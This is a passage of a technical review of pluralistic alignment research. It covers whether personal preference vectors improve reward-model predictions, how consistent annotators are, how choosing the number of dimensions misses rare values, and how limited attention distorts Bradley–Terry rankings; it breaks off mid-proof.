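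The technical assumptions are easier to accept if there are many varied annotators, but the weighted sum is again a simplification. The proof also uses the true number of factors behind each annotator's scores and the true number shared by all annotators, neither of which researchers would know in advance.

Ng and colleagues did not test this theorem on text. Their text experiments cover an easier case, in which the spurious feature is already labelled. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers during training but did so less reliably in the tests. Their method's lowest accuracy across the tests was 63 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary reward model.

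That version keeps only factors that are statistically independent of the labelled feature. If it treated the doctor's specialty as spurious in the patient's record, it would also discard the explaining, because the two always occur together.

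## Checking recovered dimensions against people

Suppose researchers model many patients' choices of doctor and name one of the model's dimensions "autonomy". A woman who likes long explanations gets a high weight on it. The name is a guess about why she picks the doctors she does. Researchers can check this guess in several ways, but it could pass any of them and still be wrong.

| Check | What success means for this patient | How the name could still be wrong |
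|---|---|---|
| Prediction of new choices | The model predicts which doctor she picks next | A surface feature, such as family practice, still accompanies the explanations |
| Agreement with an independent measure | Her weight matches her answers to a questionnaire about autonomy | Both reflect something else, such as anxiety about treatment |
| Stability | Her weight hardly changes when researchers use other choices or ask her again | The model makes the same mistake every time |
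| Recovery of planted signals | The method recovers weights that researchers gave to simulated patients | Real patients' values are weaker or take another form |
| Endorsement | She agrees that autonomy matters to her | Almost anyone would agree |

Psychologists say a measure has predictive validity if it accurately predicts behaviour, and convergent validity if it agrees with another measure of the same thing. Discriminant validity here means that patients' autonomy weights should correlate less with their scores for other values, such as security, than with another measure of autonomy. Comparing patients' average scores across countries would also require measurement invariance, which means that the measure works the same way in each country.

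Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a similar list of criteria for latent dimensions. The dimensions should stay stable when researchers resample the data, work on new questions, and predict better than simple facts about a person or a few of that person's earlier answers. People should also confirm any value labels. The comparison with simpler predictors matters a great deal for person vectors, because a model can predict someone's choices well just by learning what nearly everyone likes. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can match people's answers without finding their reasons. So far, the partial match between annotators' explanations and sparse features is the closest thing to a test of reasons in Community Alignment.

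### Does a person's own vector help?

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues split person p's weights into a shared part w̄ and a personal part δ_p. A reply x with embedding h then gets the score

score of x for p = h·V(w̄ + δ_p)

As before, V holds the model's dimensions. Training fits V, w̄ and every δ_p together, with separate penalties on the size of the shared direction Vw̄ and of each personal departure Vδ_p. Neither Vw̄ nor Vδ_p depends on the choice of axes. Weights can be negative, so two people can want opposite things on the same dimension.

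The main test is whether a person's own direction predicts their held-out choices better than the direction of someone else picked at random. It should, if the directions contain anything specific to that person.

Eldagla and colleagues first tried this on 60 simulated people, each with their own likes and dislikes among ten qualities. They all judged replies from the same pool of 1,200. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent of the choices, while each person's own direction predicted 91 per cent. Averaged over four runs, a person's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero.

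The simulated people may have been unusually easy to tell apart. A model with only one dimension predicted 89 per cent of their choices, so they seem to have differed mostly along that dimension, despite the ten qualities.

With the real annotators, the model learned shared preferences rather than individual ones. The main analysis of Community Alignment covered 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model predicted about 67 per cent of their held-out choices, three percentage points more than the reward model that supplied the embeddings. Setting every personal part to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal parts also did not help when the researchers removed the penalty on them, or among the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs.

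Knowing a few of a new person's choices did not help either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted V and w̄ to 140 of the annotators, then estimated only the personal part for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from the new person | Accuracy, shared direction | Accuracy with personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 |
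| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 |

The losses are about as large as the variation between runs, so they may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. PReF's simulated users, by contrast, became clearly easier to predict as the number of answers rose from five to twenty.

### The bug in LoRe's data

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code for comparison. The code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the right reply by avoiding the brackets. Once both replies had the same format, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to 0.59, roughly the level of the original reward model. According to private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the bug explains why their published figures were higher.

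Held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test data also contained the brackets. Swapping people's vectors probably would have revealed it, since another person's weights can detect a bracket as well as one's own.

### What the null result leaves open

A null result can mean that there was no signal to find or that the method missed it. To see which was more likely, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings. They removed the existing preference along a chosen direction, then gave two groups of people opposite preferences along it. Accuracy was 0.54 without a planted signal and 0.83 with a signal half as long as a typical difference vector, even with only 15 pairs per person.

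The planted signal was very strong. A vector of 4,096 numbers typically has about 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction, because 64 is the square root of 4,096, so the planted signal was around 32 times as large as the usual variation along such a direction. Making it eight times stronger did not improve accuracy, so the test was already about as easy as it could be. A test with much weaker signals would be more informative about real preferences, but the researchers report none between zero and one half. Two opposed camps are also easier to detect than a thousand people who each differ in their own way.

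The null result is good evidence against large differences between annotators along fixed directions in these embeddings. Smaller differences could exist and barely affect accuracy. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of Community Alignment's annotators prefer prose to lists, and that this feature matters in 16 per cent of pairs. Knowing who those annotators are would therefore change the prediction in at most about 3 per cent of cases. If accuracy in those cases rose from 40 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.6 percentage points.

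Too little data may also be a problem, particularly in PRISM, which has roughly a tenth as many pairs per person as Community Alignment. Even in Community Alignment, 225 pairs may represent only about 75 decisions, because picking the best of four replies produces three pairs. But there was no gain among the annotators with the most data, which suggests that a modest increase would not be enough.

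All the embeddings came from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Developers train such models to give a single score, so the embeddings may have lost information about qualities on which people's preferences cancel out. Values also may not act as fixed directions. Someone might want candour about her work and gentleness about her family, and a single weight on candour would average the two. Finally, the replies may hardly differ on some values that matter to people.

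### Similar scores from different directions

Resampling the data can also show whether a dimension is stable enough to name. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The two directions' scores on new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. Yet the cosine between the directions was only 0.37, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were perpendicular.

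This can happen because replies barely vary along many directions in the embedding space, so the weights there can change a lot with little effect on the scores. A researcher who named the dimension by looking at the direction itself might therefore give the two halves different names, even though both halves give higher scores to the same replies.

Concept directions, which researchers use to supply such names, have a similar weakness, since they can depend on which model wrote the texts used to compute them. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts to write contrasting texts for six concepts, such as confidence and creativity, then computed a direction for each concept from each model's texts. The average cosine between the two versions of a direction was 0.67. For repetition, the two versions pointed in somewhat opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.25.

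Individual people's directions looked as stable as the shared direction, but only because they consisted almost entirely of it. Their stability is therefore not evidence that they capture anything specific to each person.

### When people reverse their own choices

No model can reliably predict a choice that a person would not make again. Kidney allocation is a good case for measuring how often people change their answers, because the options are lists of known facts and the decision is serious. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people each answered at least 300 questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared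 twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features varied.

On the pairs where almost everyone agreed, people made their own usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. In one of these, patient A received 53 per cent of all choices, but people kept to their usual choice 86 per cent of the time, so the near-even split reflects lasting disagreement between people and not only individual wavering. By Saravanan and colleagues' measure, this implies a disagreement τ of roughly 0.5 or more, where the maximum is 1.

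People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness probably does not explain most of the reversals. Reversals were more common when a person's fitted scores for the two patients were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Boerstler and colleagues note that people may have been indifferent in such cases.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. They find this small gap surprising, but the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the same-person models used one session each and were therefore noisier. Even for simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, single-session models agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

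Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Some relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, which could reflect either clearer thinking or fatigue. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person, and its error rate was 16 points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent.

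People may be less consistent about chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies written with and without access to personal information about them, in answer to their own past questions. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, and they preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent for strong preferences and 59 per cent for slight ones. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so the figures might be higher if people had to pick one reply.

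PRISM contains some accidental repeats. One annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* classifies 25 of 44 such inconsistencies as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, they do not show how common the problem is.

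Repeated answers set a ceiling on accuracy. If a person picks reply A with probability q each time, the best prediction is always the likelier reply, which is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). Two separate answers agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

If people are equally unsure about every pair, an agreement of 0.68 means that they pick their preferred reply 80 per cent of the time, so no model can exceed 80 per cent accuracy. If they are instead certain on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the same agreement means that they are certain on 36 per cent of pairs, and the ceiling on accuracy is 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68 per cent. For any mixture of the two cases, the ceiling falls in between.

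Ten people are too few to estimate these limits precisely. But if Community Alignment's annotators are about as consistent as these ten, the 67 per cent that Reward Basis Decomposition achieved is between 1 and 13 points below the ceiling. Person vectors would then have much less room to improve predictions than the 33 points between 67 and 100 per cent.

### Stated values and ranked actions

Another way to check values against behaviour is to start with what people say matters to them. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to rate the importance of curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness from 0 to 1. The participants then ranked possible actions in 11 household scenarios. A neural network estimated how much each action served each value, and a program combined these estimates with each person's ratings to predict their ranking.

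The similarity score is the average share of actions that the two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on.

| Prediction | Similarity to the person's ranking | First choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot with the person's ratings | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| ValuePilot without the ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5 with the person's ratings | 69.2% | 38.0% |

Even random rankings have an average similarity of (n + 1)/(2n) for n actions, which is 55 per cent for ten actions and 60 per cent for five. By this measure, the program may therefore have done little better than chance without people's ratings, but the ratings clearly helped.

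The improvement may not have come from using each participant's own value ratings. If most participants rated happiness above curiosity, average ratings could have produced much of the same improvement. Luo and colleagues did not report a test with average ratings or another participant's ratings. That kind of comparison showed no benefit from personalization in PRISM and Community Alignment. The researchers also asked participants to let their stated values guide their rankings, so some of the agreement came from the instructions.

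The kidney study gave participants no such instruction, and the weights they stated sometimes differed from those inferred from their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The gap was largest among participants whose choices were most consistent. They named several features as important but seemed to use only a few. Their choices may have shown what they cared about better than their reports did, or they may have cared about features that rarely changed a decision.

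Asking people whether they endorse a finished profile does not easily settle such cases, because participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study preferred their edited summaries even though these did not give better predictions. A stricter test would show each person their own profile and a stranger's, unlabeled, and ask which one describes them.

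## The number of dimensions, and the rare and fine-grained values left out

A person's profile can only include values for which the model has a dimension. A model with too few dimensions lumps different concerns together, while one with too many has to estimate each person's weights from very little evidence. Researchers usually choose the number based on variance explained, held-out accuracy or ease of interpretation, all of which tend to leave out values that seldom come up.

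### Variance explained

Principal component analysis orders its components by variance. A researcher may keep enough of them to account for, say, 90 per cent of the total variance, or plot the variances and stop at the "elbow", where the curve flattens.

Suppose the two replies in a pair differ on some quality a fraction q of the time, by an amount s, and either reply is equally likely to have more of it. The variance of their difference along that dimension is then qs².

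| Dimension | Share of pairs | Size of difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for religious duty | 3% | 1 | 0.03 × 1² = 0.03 |
| Use of lists | 60% | 0.5 | 0.60 × 0.5² = 0.15 |

Lists contribute five times as much variance as religious duty, although the replies differ twice as much on religious duty when it comes up. For the two variances to be equal, the differences on religious duty would have to be about 2.2. The calculation also leaves out how much people care about each. Both variances would be the same even for a reader who barely notices lists but would reject any reply that slighted her faith.

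### Held-out accuracy

Another approach is to fit the model with different numbers of dimensions and keep the number that best predicts choices not used in fitting. The best number is not always small. In *EigenBench* (2025), language models judge one another's answers against a written constitution. With one dimension, all the judges interpret the constitution in the same way and differ only in how strong their preferences are. The best predictions often came from the maximum number of dimensions, equal to the number of judges, which gives each judge its own interpretation.

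People can supply far fewer comparisons than language models, which can produce them almost without limit. If a value decides 3 per cent of comparisons for 5 per cent of people, it affects 0.15 per cent of the data (0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015). A model that guesses on those comparisons gets half of them right, so learning the value perfectly would raise its overall accuracy by only 0.075 percentage points. Even if the model had been getting all of them wrong, the gain would be just 0.15 points.

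Ordinary variation between runs is much larger than the gain of 0.075 points. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran their reward model five times on each of two datasets. The standard error of its accuracy was 0.56 points on PRISM and 1.85 on Chatbot Arena, about 7 and 25 times that gain.

In a dataset the size of Community Alignment, the value would affect about 350 comparisons by 180 people, or about two each. A researcher who looked only at those comparisons would see accuracy rise from 50 to 100 per cent, but would already have to know about the value to pick them out.

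The same problem affects the search for an elbow in accuracy. P-GenRM writes a description of each user's preferences, sorts the descriptions into groups called prototypes, and can draw on similar users when it scores a reply. Its developers chose 50 prototypes based on the variance retained and then checked the effect on accuracy. On PRISM, accuracy was 65.3 per cent without prototypes, 67.5 with 50 and 67.2 with 125. They suggest that very fine groups add noise, but the results for 50 and 125 prototypes are within a standard error of each other. If a finer division raised accuracy by five points for one user in twenty, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.25 points.

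An elbow can also come too early. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the goals of artificial agents that choose between objects with ten features. Adding dimensions to the model reduced the loss up to eight dimensions, after which it levelled off, possibly because two features mattered little to the agents' choices or overlapped with the others. The researchers used ten dimensions anyway, so that each could correspond to a feature. They could do this because they had a list of the features, and nobody has a complete list of human values.

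### Interpretability

Researchers may also stop adding dimensions when they can no longer interpret the new ones. Movva and colleagues kept their sparse autoencoders to 32 features because larger autoencoders mostly produced near-duplicates. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that in six datasets, only 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal that embeddings can predict.

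Rare values are harder to name because there are fewer examples to compare. A value present in 3 per cent of pairs would appear about three times in a random sample of 100, and those three pairs would probably share several other features by chance, such as topic or length. Some methods also exclude rare values. By default, inverse constitutional AI drops any principle that applies to fewer than a tenth of comparisons, so it would discard this value even if the value predicted the choice in every pair where it applied.

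### The argument for a low-dimensional bottleneck

A small number of dimensions might do more than make a model convenient. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people's values can be learned only because they have few dimensions. Its author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers. It runs roughly as follows:

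1. Evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels, so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour locally.
2. A small number of quantities, k, therefore drives people's behaviour, even if what they find rewarding looks far more complicated.
3. Inferring someone's values from behaviour takes an unreasonable number of examples when k is large, but may be feasible when k is small.
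4. Human values are therefore learnable because of this compression. Their inconsistency is no obstacle, since it is what one would expect when compression loses information.

The numbers behind the third premise come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how a program can learn a task by watching an expert. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A program can then come within ε of the expert's performance, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if it sees m demonstrations, where

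m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. The post takes ε as 0.1 and δ as 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Planning horizon | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

According to the post, "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes 20 billion samples, but a small k cuts the requirement by a factor of about 200.

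However, the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With the post's values of ε and δ, the formula gives a billion demonstrations for that case, but the program came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, it learned to imitate each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit other cars, from two minutes of one person's driving. On the grid, the program needed fewer demonstrations when it knew in advance which features mattered. So fewer dimensions probably make learning easier, but the table greatly exaggerates the difficulty.

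The theorem also assumes that the features are known, whereas someone studying human values has to discover them. It guarantees only that the program will perform about as well as the expert, which the program may do without recovering the expert's reward function. According to the post, working out the structure of the bottleneck could still be very difficult.

Commenters questioned the link between a simple brain mechanism and simple values. One pointed out that a brain with simple reward functions can still learn complicated values from long and particular experience, much as an AI can learn complicated things from its training data. Another discussed evidence that a single direction inside a language model can control how "good" or "evil" its behaviour is. The commenter wrote that such a model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but that an alien could not learn what an elephant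 is from one number along it. Someone replied, conceding that each dimension may take a long description. Even ten dimensions could therefore be very hard to learn.

### What an elbow would show

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test in which researchers would ask people to compare options that bear on their values and see how well they could predict further answers after N comparisons. According to the post, the improvement should level off when N is between the order of k log k and the order of k², at about 150 comparisons for k near 10.

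These expressions leave out constant factors. If the constants are 1, an elbow at 150 is consistent with any k from about 12 to about 40. The test might distinguish ten dimensions from a thousand, but not ten from thirty.

Choosing the number of dimensions by where predictive accuracy levels off would miss rare values. Suppose ten common values decide 95 per cent of comparisons and 100 rare values decide 0.05 per cent each. If people always follow their values, a model that includes only the common values and picks at random in the other comparisons is right 97.5 per cent of the time. Adding a rare value raises accuracy by only 0.025 percentage points, so the accuracy curve looks flat after ten dimensions when there are really 110. Someone who answers 150 randomly chosen comparisons has a 93 per cent chance of never seeing one decided by a particular rare value.

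With real annotators, performance may not rise at all. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from fitting a new person's weights to between 5 and 50 comparisons.

The post cites two findings as evidence that values have few dimensions. Most of the best-performing heads from Luo and colleagues' principal components were among the first 40, and in another study, four components reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training on a language model. Both findings may describe the data rather than the people. Luo and colleagues' components are the main ways in which replies differ, and similar chatbots' replies will differ in few ways no matter who reads them.

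### When no reply expresses the value

In the Community Alignment study, Zhang and colleagues measured how much chatbot replies differ in the values they express. They used the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. These are among the broadest value dimensions proposed, so a dataset that misses them is unlikely to capture finer ones.

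The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked the best of four replies. Three replies were hand-picked, one from each end of a value dimension and one in between, and the fourth was the ordinary reply of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang and colleagues scored the hand-picked replies 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores of each person's choices to find that person's position on each dimension.

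People in every country varied widely on both axes, but the 21 language models that answered the same prompts did not. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and only 41 per cent of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both axes.

That percentage is less certain than it looks. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned these two axes, so a participant would have seen around seven for each. The main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, which Americans chose 61 per cent of the time, so a typical American's position on an axis rests on about three choices. Even people who chose at random among the hand-picked replies would be widely scattered, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The popularity of the ordinary reply also suggests that many people outside the models' range were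 content with what the models wrote.

The evidence that the models' own replies are alike is stronger, since it averages over all the prompts and 20 runs per model. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies independently from one model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional reply and 30 per cent a survival-oriented one. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values. Asking in a single request for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60 and 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

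No amount of feedback can reveal who holds traditional values if no reply in the dataset expresses them. If 15 per cent of the sets of replies contain a traditional one, more feedback helps, but researchers need four times as many sets as they would at 60 per cent to observe the same number of relevant choices.

Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects training by replacing the annotators with a GPT-4o judge that always picked the reply closest to a given value. They kept PRISM's prompts and varied only the source of the replies. The table shows results for a small Llama model trained directly on the chosen and rejected replies. Each figure is the share of tests in which the judge rated the trained model closer to the value than the original model was, so 50 per cent means no change.

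| Value | One model, independent replies | 21 models, PRISM's original replies | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

So one model with the right instruction was more useful than 21 models without it. The diverse replies gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, which covered four training methods, two model sizes and four values. But the replies were judged strictly by one value at a time, and real annotators don't choose that way. The experiment therefore shows that the replies contain the necessary information, but not how easily it could be recovered from people's choices.

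Asking a language model for diverse values also leaves the choice of values to the model, and four replies cannot represent dozens of narrow values. The choice of prompts narrows the range further. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama write prompts for Community Alignment, they told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, among other subjects. Values that matter mainly in those areas could come up only in conversations that annotators started themselves. Annotators over 55 were also harder to include, because they had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

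### People with uncommon preferences

Even when the replies differ on a value, a model may learn little about the few people who hold it. Training minimizes the average error over all comparisons, and most comparisons come from people with common preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model information about each person solves this problem.

All of their users were simulated. The first test, Personal-LLM, had 100 users, who each scored replies with a random mixture of ten existing reward models. The settings usually put almost all of a user's weight on one model. Zhao and colleagues checked how often the other users would have made the same choices as each user, and called the 15 users with the least agreement the minority. In the second test, DSP, 500 users each preferred one of five writing styles. Sixty per cent liked academic replies and 25 per cent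 liked business ones. The minority consisted of three groups of 5 per cent each, who liked entertaining, literary or ordinary replies.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
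| Personalized RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority choices | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On Personal-LLM, variational preference learning predicted the majority's preferences correctly 87 per cent of the time but the minority's only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. On DSP it did worse than guessing for the minority, presumably because it had learned that people like academic replies and applied this to users who preferred something else. Group preference optimization, which predicts preferences from a few examples, had the same problem. Personalized RLHF, which learns a separate embedding for each user, did much better, so the problem depends a good deal on the method.

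PAFO starts from personalized RLHF and adds two steps. Zhao and colleagues first train a model on everyone's choices, then make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's choices alone. This gives them a specialist for each group. They then train one final model on everyone's choices while also teaching it to imitate the relevant specialist. For a literary user, for example, the final model learns to match the probability that the literary specialist gives to the chosen reply. The training loss is

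α × (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the specialist)

where α sets the balance. The final model no longer needs to know which group a user belongs to.

The aim is a Pareto improvement, which makes some group better off and no group worse off. This is difficult because a model specialized for one group can be inaccurate for another. On DSP, a minority specialist was right 83 per cent of the time for the minority but only 49 per cent for the majority. The final model kept part of the specialist's benefit, gaining almost five points for the minority over personalized RLHF on both tests, with no loss for the majority.

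Zhao and colleagues emphasize gains of 18 and 43 points for the minority over an ordinary reward model, but most of that improvement came from personalized RLHF. The advantage over giving minority choices extra weight is also small. On Personal-LLM it is 1.7 points, or five of the minority's 300 test comparisons.

It is unclear how well this would work with real people. Zhao and colleagues knew which users belonged to the minority because they had created them, whereas a developer would have to infer this from a few choices by each user. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not have people check the results. The uncommon preferences in DSP are hardly values either, since their example is a literary user who wants job-hunting advice written in verse.

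P-GenRM provides some contrary evidence from real people. It sorted PRISM users' preferences into groups of between 18 and 930 comparisons. Accuracy was 65.3 per cent when averaged over comparisons and 65.2 per cent when averaged over groups, which gives the smallest group as much weight as the largest. If accuracy had been much worse for small groups, the second figure would have been clearly lower.

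Accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58 to 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would make accuracy vary by about 4.7 points in a group of the median size, 105 comparisons, so the groups may all have had much the same accuracy. With that much chance variation, the data also could not reveal a moderate disadvantage for any one small group.

Other models did show a gap on PRISM. For an ordinary reward model with 70 billion parameters, P-GenRM reports 63.4 per cent over comparisons and 60.6 per cent over groups. If both figures come from the same model, the 2.8-point gap is a real disadvantage for smaller groups, but it is far smaller than the gaps of 30 points or more among simulated users. Zhao and colleagues designed their simulated users to disagree sharply, while PRISM's participants probably agree about most replies.

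A rare value can also be hidden within a large group. P-GenRM grouped users by its own descriptions of what they wanted, which mostly concern qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and fluency. Someone whose religion matters in one conversation out of thirty could easily end up in a large group of people who like accurate answers. The model might then predict most of her choices correctly but fail whenever her religion mattered.

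### Conflicts inside a broad value

A model can also lose a narrow value by merging it with a similar one. In Schwartz's list of ten values, for example, universalism is a single value, which his list of 19 divides into concern for nature, concern for people and tolerance.

Suppose Dora gives nature a weight of 2 and the welfare of strangers a weight of 0, and Emil's weights are the reverse. In 97 per cent of the comparisons they see, one reply is considerate towards both nature and people and the other is careless about both. The remaining 3 per cent concern a proposed dam, with one reply arguing for protecting the river and the other for giving poor households cheap electricity. A model with a single universalism dimension averages the two concerns and gives both Dora and Emil a weight of 2.

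| Comparison | Difference in concern for nature and people | Dora picks the first reply | Emil picks the first reply | Prediction of the broad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate or careless | +1, +1 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| River or electricity | +1, −1 | 88% | 12% | 50% |

The broad model gives Dora and Emil identical profiles and treats both as indifferent on the only question that divides them. It still looks excellent by the usual criteria. Its one dimension accounts for 97 per cent of the variance, and adding a second would raise accuracy only from 86.9 to 88.1 per cent. The dimension's name would also seem right to anyone who read the examples.

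A researcher could find the conflict by writing more pairs in which the parts of a broad value favour different options, and measuring accuracy on those pairs alone. On 100 pairs about dams, wind farms and grazing rights, the broad model would be correct about half the time for both Dora and Emil, while a model with separate dimensions could reach 88 per cent.

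## Values that are hard to notice, compare or put into words

Asking Dora about more dams would reveal her concern for rivers only if she could tell which reply would protect one. Even then, her choices might misrepresent what she values. Four things can go wrong:

- She overlooks the difference. Both replies promise to protect the river, but a figure buried in one of them implies that it would run dry every August.
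- She cannot say why she chose. She prefers whichever reply comes second, and explains that its argument was clearer.
- She forms the preference only when someone asks. She has never thought about dams abroad. She picks one plan over another, but gives the other a higher mark when she rates them separately.
- She refuses to trade. No saving on electricity would make her accept the loss of the river.

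In a preference dataset, all of these look like ordinary choices.

### Differences that people overlook

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of choosing reply i over reply j become

ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij (R_i − R_j)

R_i is the score the person would give reply i after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β_ij is zero if the person does not notice the difference between replies i and j at all, and it grows as the difference becomes easier to see. The default η_ij covers anything that favours one reply regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen. The Bradley–Terry model is the case in which β is 1 and η is 0 for every pair. Rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop gathering information once it takes more effort than it is worth, motivates the formula but does not strictly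 imply it.

Suppose a subtle error makes one reply 3 points worse than another, but β is only 0.05. The log-odds are then 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and people choose the better reply 54 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would score the two replies as almost equally good.

Attention changes only the units of the scores if it is the same for every pair, but if it varies, the model can rank replies in the wrong order even when most people choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, the true values of replies A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Attention might vary because B and C are short lists, which are easy to compare, while A is a page of dense reasoning.

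| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that 53 per cent of people would choose it over A, though 60 per cent choose A. Because the scores follow the Borda count, B's wide margin over C raises its score. That margin was wide only because the difference between them was easy to see.

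These shares are almost the same as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a misleading ranking. In that example, everyone saw the options clearly but people wanted different things, whereas here everyone would agree if they looked closely enough. A developer with only the vote totals could not tell which had happened.

If one score per reply is enough to explain preferences, the log-odds of preferring one reply to another must add up. If they are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, they should be 2.4 for A over C. Xing looked for departures from this rule in Chatbot Arena votes, treating each language model as one option. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes between 32 models. Departures from the rule made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where one score per model was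 enough (p = 0.008).

A single set of scores probably does not fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is tiny, about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for chance. The votes are weaker evidence about attention because, as Xing acknowledges, pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same mismatches. The excess was largest for coding prompts, as the attention account predicts, but it was not statistically significant there. Mathematical prompts showed no excess, although mathematical answers also take effort to check.

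More votes of the same kind cannot separate reward from attention, as a short proof shows. Take any scores v and any attention multipliers, and set the defaults to

η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij (v_i − v_j)

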